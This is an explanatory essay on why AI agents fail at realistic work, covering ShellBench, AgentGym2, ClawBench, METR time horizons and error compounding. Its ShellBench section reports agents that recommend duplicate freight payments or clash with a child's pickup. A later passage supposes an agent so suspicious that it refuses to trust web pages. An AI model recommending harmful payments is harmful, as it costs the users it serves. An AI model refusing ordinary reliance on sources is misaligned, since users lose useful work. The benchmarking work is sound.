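A tenant who writes to a chatbot about an eviction has much the same difficulty as a patient, because knowing which facts matter takes expertise the tenant lacks. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, about three quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. In a survey the paper cites, senior judges and court clerks said these people often leave out important information or bury it in a long story.

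The paper argues that legal benchmarks measure how models perform in the best case, when a lawyer has already done much of the work by picking out the relevant facts and putting them in a sensible order. Models that score better may therefore help lawyers, who can write such prompts, more than people who can't afford a lawyer. The gap between the two groups could even widen as models improve.

This is plausible, but the paper's experiment tests only the easier part of the argument. Adding typos or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery lowered the accuracy of three small OpenAI models on 100 law exam questions. The questions still contained every fact needed for the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when a tenant fails to mention a letter from the landlord.

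Without a chatbot, most people who don't have a lawyer would realistically use a search engine or nothing. A chatbot could therefore leave them better off even if it helps them less than it helps lawyers. But Bean and colleagues' study gives a reason not to assume this, since the control group did at least as well with ordinary web searches as other participants did with a chatbot.

### The model's failure or the user's

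The argument for blaming the user is that nobody can give good advice about a symptom they haven't heard of. When given the full scenarios, the models in the Oxford trial nearly always named a relevant condition. Participants often ignored correct suggestions, and several mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. Liu and colleagues similarly attribute the failure to the interaction between user and model, and say it does not show that the model lacks ability.

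The case for blaming the model is that getting information out of people is part of the job. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. A doctor who listened to only half the story and offered two or three possible diagnoses, most of them wrong, could not fairly blame the patient for choosing a wrong one.

How far these failures count as brittleness depends on what a competent person would have done with the same messages. An omitted symptom makes a case harder for a doctor too, so a wrong diagnosis isn't enough to show brittleness. Failing to ask an obvious question is better evidence, and so is giving opposite advice to two people who describe the same symptoms in much the same way. The snowball problem is probably better evidence too, because a person who had said "three hours" would normally correct the answer on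 learning that the snowballs melt. However, Laban and Hayashi did not have people play the assistant, and some people might also have lost track after several messages.

Developers share the responsibility, because they decide how readily a chatbot asks questions. MAI-DxO's results show that AI can gather missing facts step by step when its designers make that the task. General chatbots have to serve both people who want an answer at once and people who would be safer if the chatbot asked a few questions first. A quick guess is fine for a request to rename a file, but for a sudden severe headache, $L$ is so large that even a small chance of guessing wrong justifies asking another question or immediately advising the user to call an ambulance.

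## Cluttered workspaces, failing tools and changing websites

An agent can often look up a missing fact instead of asking the user. If the office manager doesn't mention how much the publisher owes Marlow Print, the agent can open the folder and read the invoices. But anything it opens may be out of date, incomplete or wrong, and the agent will act on what it reads.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It observes the situation, chooses an action, reads the result and revises its plan. The model can only produce text, so to open a file it writes a request in a format that the harness recognises. The harness opens the file and adds the contents to the prompt. The model then reads the whole prompt again, including the record of its earlier steps, and writes its next request. If $h_t$ is the prompt at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the result, then

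$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=(h_t,a_t,o_t).$$

In the first expression, the model draws its action from the probabilities $\pi$ it calculates from the prompt. In the second, the action and its result become part of the next prompt. A wrong figure that enters the prompt at step 3 is still there at step 30 unless the harness removes it, and every action in between may depend on it.

Each part of the loop has its own typical fault. When the agent observes, it may read an outdated record, such as the supplier list with Marlow Print's closed account. When it chooses an action, the tool it needs may be missing, or a button may have moved on a website. The action may return an error message or, worse, a list of payments that stops at the first hundred with no warning that there are more. When the agent revises its plan and writes its report, it may leave out something it found earlier,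 such as the change of account number.

### A hundred everyday tasks

The largest recent test of agents in cluttered workspaces is ShellBench. The OpenClaw Foundation, which supports an open-source harness for personal assistants, released it with several partners on 24 November 2026. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) took about 10.5 million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share and grouped similar ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, then wrote a scenario for each of 233 large groups. Developers built tasks from these scenarios and included the files and applications that the user might have on a computer. Two people checked each workspace, and two senior reviewers each had to accept the finished task independently.

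The typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, including emails, calendar exports, receipts, spreadsheets and saved web pages. Some files are out of date or contradict one another, and some workspaces contain phishing emails. For 90 of the 100 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol inspects the agent's files and grades them against a list of yes-or-no criteria. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Ordinary test programs grade the other ten.

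The researchers ran twelve models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts each time. That would make 54,000 runs, but one model could not run in one harness without modification, which left 53,100. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, names the same twelve models as the paper, none of them from Nvidia. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, gives the number as 13 and includes Nvidia among the developers, possibly because the paper mentions a planned follow-up with Nvidia's Nemotron models.

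This table gives the results, in per cent, for seven of the models, averaged over harnesses and effort levels. The last column gives the pass rate after the researchers dropped the criteria about naming sources and handling out-of-date information.

| Model | Passed one attempt | Passed all three attempts | Failed a safety criterion | Passed under looser marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 48.8 | 9.4 | 74.7 |
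| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 47.0 | 12.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4 | 45.8 | 9.7 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7 | 44.8 | 20.6 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 29.4 | 16.2 | 64.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 8.5 | 20.6 | 38.4 |

The top three scores are too close for their order to mean much, but a run cost about $1.10 with Astra and about $0.19 with Sol. More reasoning helped the weaker models most. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 48.9% at its highest, while the top three gained only three or four points and Gemini 4 Carbon lost four. More thinking time alone therefore seems unlikely to close the best models' remaining gap.

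### Choosing a restaurant

In one task, the agent must pick a restaurant for a woman named Zainab and three friends that evening. The workspace has 180 files. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but according to an email from that afternoon, it has closed for a private party. A Thai restaurant has a free table, but at its other branch, which is farther away. One friend can't eat shellfish, including shrimp paste, and another can't eat sesame. Zainab leaves work at 6.20 and has to be back online by 8.45. The right answer is an Indian restaurant where she already has a booking and a voucher keeps the bill near the group's usual level.

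Agents handled the conflicting records very well. They chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts. But only 152 attempts passed, because the request also asked for "the exact files" behind the decision on budget and timing, and 331 attempts failed solely because they didn't name them all. Without that one criterion, 91% would have passed instead of 29%. (The paper's appendix gives 518 of 846 attempts as failing on the sources alone, evidently from a larger set of runs, and the proportion is almost the same.)

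How serious it is to leave out a file name depends on what the user wanted. Zainab would still have had a good dinner, but to pass, the note had to identify five records: the group chat, the calendar, the receipts from earlier dinners, the booking confirmation and the voucher list. A helpful friend might have thought it enough to mention two. An answer that omits one file name fails, just like one that sends four people to a closed restaurant. However, the user did ask for the files, and in a dispute over an invoice the supporting documents can matter as much as the amount.

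Rubio-Licht reports that 51% of all failures on ShellBench involved an omission, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the information. In *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, Faisal (2026) conflates the two figures, attributing 51% of failures to agents that found the right information but left part of the job undone. If Rubio-Licht's percentages are right, the share of such failures is 0.51 × 0.87, or about 44%.

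The paper breaks failures down differently, but its results make a large share plausible. Without the criteria on naming sources, about a fifth of the failed attempts would have passed, averaged over the eleven models that ran in every harness. Without the criteria on out-of-date information as well, about 30% would have passed. The two groups of criteria apparently overlap, since some criteria require the record that settles a conflict. Even under this looser marking, Astra failed a quarter of its attempts, so missing file names are far from the only problem.

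Koc argues that finding information and preserving it until the final answer are different abilities. The dinner task supports this, but it also suggests that some of the omissions are habitual and easy to change. When GPT-6.1 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's harness, eight of nine attempts failed only because they didn't name the sources. In OpenClaw, only one of nine failed for that reason. The model was the same, so something in OpenClaw's instructions or tools must have made the model more likely to name its sources.

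### One attempt and three

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of single attempts. Over three attempts at each task, it passed 75.1% of the tasks at least once and 48.8% all three times. Rubio-Licht writes that accuracy dropped from 75% to 49% when the researchers repeated the test, but both figures come from the same three attempts.

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be $1-(1-0.625)^3$, by the same formula as for repeated attacks, and the chance of three successes would be $0.625^3$. The measured results were quite different.

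| Three attempts at a task | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 94.7% | 75.1% |
| Three successes | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| No success | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Astra repeated its successes much more often than expected, and recovered from its failures much less often. About two thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks where all three attempts failed, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks rather than mainly random. The same figures imply that after Astra had failed a task twice, a third attempt also failed about 87% of the time, so running the agent again is unlikely to help in such cases.

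Chance still affected Astra's results, since it passed some attempts and failed others on 26.3% of the tasks. The variance formula that separates difficulty from brittleness can also be applied here, and it attributes about 63% of the variance to differences between tasks and 37% to differences between attempts at the same task. Astra was far more consistent on the desktop tasks in *cua-speedrun*, most of which it could do.

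Some of the 37% comes from errors in marking. Koc and colleagues had the judging model mark the same 40 submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. When people marked 278 of the individual criteria, they agreed with 186 of the model's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. The researchers deliberately included many fails in this sample, so it doesn't give the overall error rate. But each task has seven or eight criteria, and one mistaken fail is enough to fail a good answer, so Astra's true pass rate may be somewhat higher than 62.5%.

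Clustering does not show that the tasks are too difficult either, since an agent that never names its sources will fail the dinner task every time.

### Safety failures

In 15.7% of all runs, the agent failed at least one safety criterion, usually by doing something harmful or forbidden. In 2,589 of these runs, it met every correctness criterion, so a user who checked only whether the answer was right would have missed the safety failure.

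Some of the examples closely resemble the Marlow Print case. In a task about freight charges, agents recommended a duplicate or otherwise incorrect payment in 214 of 531 attempts (40.3%). In another task, agents replying to a clinic in 16.2% of attempts offered an appointment that clashed with work or with collecting a child. A third workspace included two people named Meera, and agents failed to name the right one as the contact for a client call 11.9% of the time.

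But the most frequent safety failure could be just an omission. Agents failed to protect the time for a child's school pickup in 79.5% of attempts at one task, and an answer that didn't mention the pickup failed automatically. The same is true of the criterion about the two Meeras. By the researchers' reading, leaving the matter out was enough to fail six of the ten safety criteria that agents failed most often in the part of the test meant for public release. These criteria therefore partly measure whether the answer is complete. Up to 711 of the unsafe runs produced no files, which is useless to the user but seldom dangerous.

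The judging model was also unreliable here. People confirmed 81 of its 84 passes on safety criteria but only 10 of its 17 fails. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 15.7% figure is more likely to be too high than too low. The freight result is harder to dismiss because an agent recommended the wrong payment rather than leaving something out.

The three models with the highest pass rates also had the fewest safety failures, with rates between 9.4% and 12.2%. Gemini 4 Carbon did nearly as well on the tasks but failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of runs. Part of this gap comes from two harnesses in which Gemini often left no files. Excluding runs that left no files, its rate was 15.8%, still well above Astra's 9.1%.

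### Tools that fail or have to be found

A tool that returns an incomplete answer can be worse than one that fails openly. Suppose the agent checks the payment system to see whether the publisher has already paid Marlow Print, and the system returns only the first 100 of 140 payments. If the payment to the printer is number 120, the agent will conclude that the invoice is unpaid and pay it again. A careful bookkeeper might notice that the list stops at exactly 100 and suspect that some payments are missing. The agent can notice this too, but only if it considers that the result could be wrong.

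Faults are hard to avoid in long jobs. If each tool call has an independent 2% chance of failing, at least one of 50 calls will fail about 64% of the time. An agent that would complete every job if its tools never failed, but that stops at the first error, would complete about 36% of these jobs.

After a time-out like the one on the Marlow Print payment, trying again is risky because the payment may have gone through even though the confirmation was lost. Software engineers often avoid the problem by attaching a unique code to each payment, so the bank recognises a repeated request and doesn't pay twice. A harness can attach the code automatically.

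In AgentGym2, Xi and colleagues' benchmark, agents also have to find some of their tools. They start with general tools for tasks such as browsing, reading files and running code, and have up to 100 rounds to search online for any others they need. GPT-5 (2025) had the highest average score, about 46%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) scored about 37%, and the best open model, Nex-N1-671B, scored 32.19%.

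More rounds of interaction did not improve results, so the weaker agents weren't just running out of time. Xi and colleagues describe some agents that explored too little and others that made things up. Data analysis was especially hard for some models because the agent had to clean the data before using it. GLM-4.6, an open model, scored 22.16% on tasks with complex tools but only 8.19% on data analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Nex-N1 models, which are strong at programming, were much more consistent.

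Models have improved quickly on one such test, AutomationBench. It has 600 business workflows across 47 simulated applications, which contain company rules and misleading records, and a program checks the final state of each application. According to the software company MindStudio, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, but still failed to complete nearly six in ten workflows correctly.

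*WildClawBench* (2026) runs 60 tasks inside OpenClaw, such as agreeing on a meeting time over several rounds of emails or finding contradictions in search results. It reports a top score of 62.2% in its original tests and 67.2% in later ones. These scores are close to the best results on ShellBench, but that may be a coincidence because the tasks and marking differ.

### Live websites

Most benchmarks use simulated websites and applications so that the test stays the same and scores can be compared, but real websites change. A shop may move its checkout button, add a cookie pop-up, or sell out of an item between the agent's search and its order. An agent may then find that the usual route it learned through the site no longer works, or that it has to abandon the plan it made on the first page.

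ClawBench tests AI agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, completed only 33% of the tasks. The result made headlines in China, including 新浪科技's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), which says that Claude, GPT and Gemini collectively crashed on real websites.

Testing agents on live websites is more realistic than testing them on copies, but the scores are harder to interpret. If an agent fails to book a haircut, the cause may be a confusing page, a check meant to block bots, or a task that would be hard on any site. The sites may also change between one model's test and the next, which may explain part of the difference between their scores.

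Agents have become better at using a screen. MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra found and clicked the right button or menu 92.7% of the time on ScreenSpot Pro, up from 76.9% for the earlier model. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whole tasks on a computer, the score rose from about 65.7% to 72.6%, and the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. The smaller gain on whole tasks seems to show that finding the right button removes only some of the obstacles to completing them.

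### How much depends on the harness

Harnesses made little difference to the average score on ShellBench. Claude Code averaged 42.9%, and the other four averaged between 45.0% and 45.2%. OpenClaw came first by only a hundredth of a point, so there is no sign that its makers tilted the test in its favour. Across the eleven models that ran in all five harnesses, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for 0.36%.

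This comparison makes the harness look less important than it is, because the models range from very weak to very strong. Among the five strongest, the choice of model explained 65.6% of the variation and the harness 16.5%. The harness could have a large effect on a particular model. Muse Wonder Full, from Meta, passed 56.0% of attempts in Pi, a small open-source harness, and 38.1% in Claude Code. It left no files behind in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, which probably explains much of the drop. GPT-6.1 Sol also did badly in Claude Code, at 53.2%, but it nearly always left files, so its low score must have another cause.

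Two studies of programming agents also found modest effects from changing the harness. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026), a VentureBeat article, describes an experiment at Shandong University with five models and nearly 500 software tasks. The most elaborate and most basic harnesses had success rates equivalent to within five percentage points, although a third harness did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome in 13% of cases, about as often as rerunning the same setup. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses for the same model. Only the largest difference was too big to attribute to chance.

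Golev also found that each harness tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran. One led mostly to reasoning errors, another to agents that didn't check their work or ran out of turns, and a third to agents that sat idle until time ran out. Someone who saw only the idle agents might conclude that the model couldn't do the task, when the software around it had let it stall.

Other reports describe much larger effects. Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, collects several, including one in which GLM 5.1 went from 19.1% to 73.4% on programming tasks when a full connection to OpenClaw replaced a minimal one. These results don't necessarily conflict with the others. Established harnesses all give a model basics such as a reliable way to edit files, so switching between them changes little, but a harness that lacks one of those basics can make a capable model score poorly. For a firm choosing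 an agent, cost may be a better reason to compare good harnesses, since Golev found that the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

### Separating the mess from the difficulty

A low score in a messy workspace doesn't show how much the mess lowered it. Astra might fail nearly four in ten ShellBench attempts because of old web pages and conflicting emails, or because reconciling a budget, two allergies and a timetable is hard even with tidy files. ClawBench, WildClawBench and the overall scores on AgentGym2 have the same limitation.

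When Koc and colleagues rescored ShellBench without the criteria about out-of-date information, Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. As a very rough estimate, old records seem to account directly for about 8 of the 37.5 points it lost. But some of the attempts that passed only after rescoring may have failed at first just because they didn't mention that a record was old. The rescoring also would not detect other errors that clutter can cause, for instance by making the relevant file hard to find.

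Part of AgentGym2 comes closer to a controlled test. In 84 of its search questions, the user misremembers some of the details. Xi and colleagues made some of these questions by adding false details to questions that had none, and checked by hand that the answer was still the same. Comparing models' performance on the two versions would show how much the false details reduce it.

Researchers could do the same with the dinner task by deleting the old web page and the confusing Thai branch while keeping every file needed for the answer. To test tools, they can have the harness deliberately return an error or a shortened list and compare the results with those from a working tool. Rabanser and colleagues included failing tools in their reliability tests.

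Koc and colleagues had people check the tasks and some of the marking, but they report no human scores on the tasks. An office worker given 188 unfamiliar files might also overlook the second Meera or recommend the wrong freight payment. If the files were the worker's own, the comparison would be unfair to the model, because the worker would remember which trip the old train page belonged to.

### Practice with messy workspaces

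Training can make agents better at this kind of work, although it is hard to tell which part of the training helps. The two Nex-N1 models in AgentGym2, which are open models given further training, scored about 9 and 11 points higher than the models they started from. They could have learned to recover from errors, but they may also just have become better at programming.

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with perfect tools and tidy files and the other with occasional errors and old records. If the second copy did better only when something went wrong, practice with faults would be the likely reason. The experiment should also test whether that copy had become too suspicious. An agent that phones the printing company about every invoice, or refuses to rely on any web page more than a week old, would avoid errors from stale records but wouldn't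 be much use to an office manager.

Parsewave, the company that worked with the OpenClaw Foundation on ShellBench, has already used the same method to make training tasks of this sort for leading AI laboratories, so ShellBench scores may rise quickly. If they do, it will be worth testing the agents in workspaces that look nothing like Parsewave's, because a model can learn a test's usual tricks, such as the restaurant that closed for a private party, without getting better at noticing that a supplier has changed banks.

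## Long tasks, untidy requirements and human judgement of the result

Paying one invoice takes a bookkeeper a few minutes, but many jobs take days. A longer job gives an agent more chances to go wrong and more decisions that its instructions don't cover. Its result may also be something no program can grade, such as a research plan. Researchers have studied the effect of task length most closely in software, where they can time people and agents on the same tasks.

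### Measuring tasks by how long people need

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures an agent's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one, which takes a person about three seconds, the agent must say which of four files is a shell script. In a task that takes about an hour, it must work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it. In an eight-hour task, it must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

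Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. Agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

$$p(t)=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When $t=h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon.

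A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

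The human times also come from people who are new to the project. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A time horizon therefore compares an agent with a capable newcomer, not with someone who knows the work well, such as a bookkeeper who has dealt with Marlow Print for years.

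### The newest horizons

Horizons have grown very quickly. METR has changed its tasks and methods since 2025, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | Spring 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Summer 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
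| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

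The longest horizons are the least certain. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It had too few long tasks, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, using estimates for the rest, as it disclosed when it enlarged the collection in January (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the model's 12-hour figure literally, even though the result had already made her forecasts for the year look too cautious.

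The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. The figure of "about a working week" is best treated as approximate.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

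A doubling of the time horizon can represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of 228 METR tasks was for AI and compares this with how long the task took people. Difficulty hardly rose with length among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

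### Sixteen kinds of messiness

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness, counting from 0 to 16 the ways a task resembles untidy real work. A task gets a point if, for example, resources are limited, the situation is novel, the environment changes while the agent is working, a mistake can't be undone, or the agent has to seek out information it hasn't been pointed to. The Marlow Print payment would probably get points for the last two, since money sent to a fraudster seldom comes back and the office manager doesn't mention the corrected invoice.

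The tasks averaged only 3.2 points for messiness, and none scored above 8. After the researchers controlled for task length, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8.1% lower. But on tasks that take people less than an hour, the models' success rate rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier half.

These results are compatible because one concerns how often models succeed and the other how quickly that rate improves. Suppose success rose from 30% to 70% on the tidier tasks and from 15% to 55% on the messier ones. The success rate on the messier tasks would be 15 points lower at both dates, but both groups would have improved by 40 points. At that pace, the messier tasks would trail by ten or eleven months. If progress had depended on tidiness, success on the messier half should have levelled off, but Kwa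 and colleagues found no sign of that.

However, this result is little evidence about very messy work. The collection was tidy overall, and even tasks in its "messier half" scored no higher than 8, while the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. We therefore can't tell whether the loss per point would shrink or grow at 12. The collection also had no tasks where success is a matter of opinion, because a program marked them all.

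Part of the 8.1% may reflect ordinary difficulty, because a changing environment makes a task harder for people too. Adjusting for human time removes some of this effect, since people take longer over harder tasks, so the figure is better evidence of brittleness than a plain comparison of scores would be. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and nobody made the same task messier and compared the results.

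### How errors compound

An agent that can do a day's work might seem able to do two days' work by carrying on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explains why it often can't. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both. Ord's model assumes that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time the task contains. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

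$$P(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon. It acts as a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a $T_{50}$ of 59 minutes. Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives

$$t=59\times\log_2(1/0.8)\approx 59\times 0.322\approx 19\text{ minutes}.$$

METR's own estimate of the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, which is close, given how noisy the data are. For 99% reliability, the model gives about 51 seconds. A firm that wants an agent to be right nearly every time should therefore expect it to manage only tasks far shorter than the headline horizon.

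The constant-risk model is a good first approximation, but several results depart from it in the same direction. It predicts that an 80% horizon will be about a third as long as the 50% one, while Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were only a quarter to a sixth as long. METR takes both horizons from one simple curve, however, so the 80% figures aren't independent measurements. A constant risk within each task could still produce this pattern if some tasks are much riskier per minute than others. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and most of Astra's failed attempts on ShellBench were similarly on tasks that it never passed. Hard tasks like these lower the success rate even at short lengths, while easy ones keep it from collapsing at long lengths.

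People's success also falls more slowly than the model predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The model would then predict about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation he gives is that the results combine stronger and weaker people, and a mixed group's success rate declines more slowly even if each person fails at a constant rate.

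Recovery can make an enormous difference. Suppose a job has $n$ steps, each with a chance $f$ of a mistake that would ruin the result, and the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes. The chance of finishing successfully is

$$\big(1-f(1-r)\big)^n.$$

An agent that has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and corrects none of them, succeeds 37% of the time. If it corrects half its mistakes, it succeeds 61% of the time, and if it corrects nine in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time. Correcting nine in ten makes its half-life about ten times as long, even though it still makes mistakes at the same rate.

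Early agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that 12 had failed because the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only 2 of 32 failed runs by the later model o1 failed for this reason. o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 of GPT-4's, though o1's failures were on harder tasks.

An agent has to notice a mistake before it can fix it. A program crash reveals the mistake immediately, but if the agent pays the wrong invoice, it may not find out until Marlow Print calls a month later.

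### Code that passes its tests

Software tests catch only some of the mistakes that matter to the people who own the code. In a review from March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into an open-source project, to judge 296 code submissions by AI agents. The submissions covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks across three projects. Of the 296 submissions, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, and the other 31 had failed and served as a check on the tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a submission.

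They also judged 47 human submissions that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. On average, acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score with this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. Roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

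Some of the rejected code did not fix the problem or broke something else. Other submissions worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Newer models' faults tended to be less serious. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, for instance, the share of acceptable work barely rose, but many submissions that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on style. GPT-5 was notably worse at style than the Claude models.

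This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they could not revise their work after review. Human programmers usually can, and the 47 human submissions had already been through that process. METR points out that better instructions might solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models lack the ability to pass review. The comparison was generous to the agents in other respects, since the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a submission include its own tests.

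The gap is also weak evidence of brittleness, since many competent programmers would fail to get a first draft accepted by a project they had never worked on. It is stronger evidence about the benchmark, because a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified did not mean that a model could resolve 60% of a project's problem reports to the maintainers' satisfaction. Acceptance also seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. This difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time.

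### Work that only people can judge

Much paid work has no automatic tests. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

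Length alone could account for much of this. Half the projects had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours or more. For an agent with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, Ord's formula gives about a 3% chance of completing a task of that length, even with tidy instructions. The formula gives a higher chance for the shorter projects, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Horizons have grown so much since then that the 2.5% is no guide to what the agents of late 2026 can do.

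More recent tests suggest that judgement is still a weakness. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some programming tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. But the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to aim for and which information to put first.

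Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks of this sort from METR's November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. This shows a limit of ability rather than brittleness, because designing a useful test is a specialist's job at which most competent people would also fail. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people, which is stronger evidence of brittleness.

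### Long tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI has measured how well its agents complete tasks that its own researchers delegate to them. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks the agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

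These rates fall more slowly with length than Ord's model predicts. In the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% should fall to about 21%, rather than the observed 35%. Perhaps the agents recover from some mistakes, or researchers hand over an eight-hour task only when it looks straightforward.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data show how far benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. He says the time horizon implied by benchmarks, at an 80% success rate, is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Other figures in his essay imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

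Naam's comparison exaggerates the effect of messiness, for two reasons. The benchmark horizons he uses are estimates from an index of general AI performance, not METR's own measurements. An 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection he discusses himself. If one delegated task in five were impossible, because the idea behind it was wrong or the data did not exist, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80% of the tasks.

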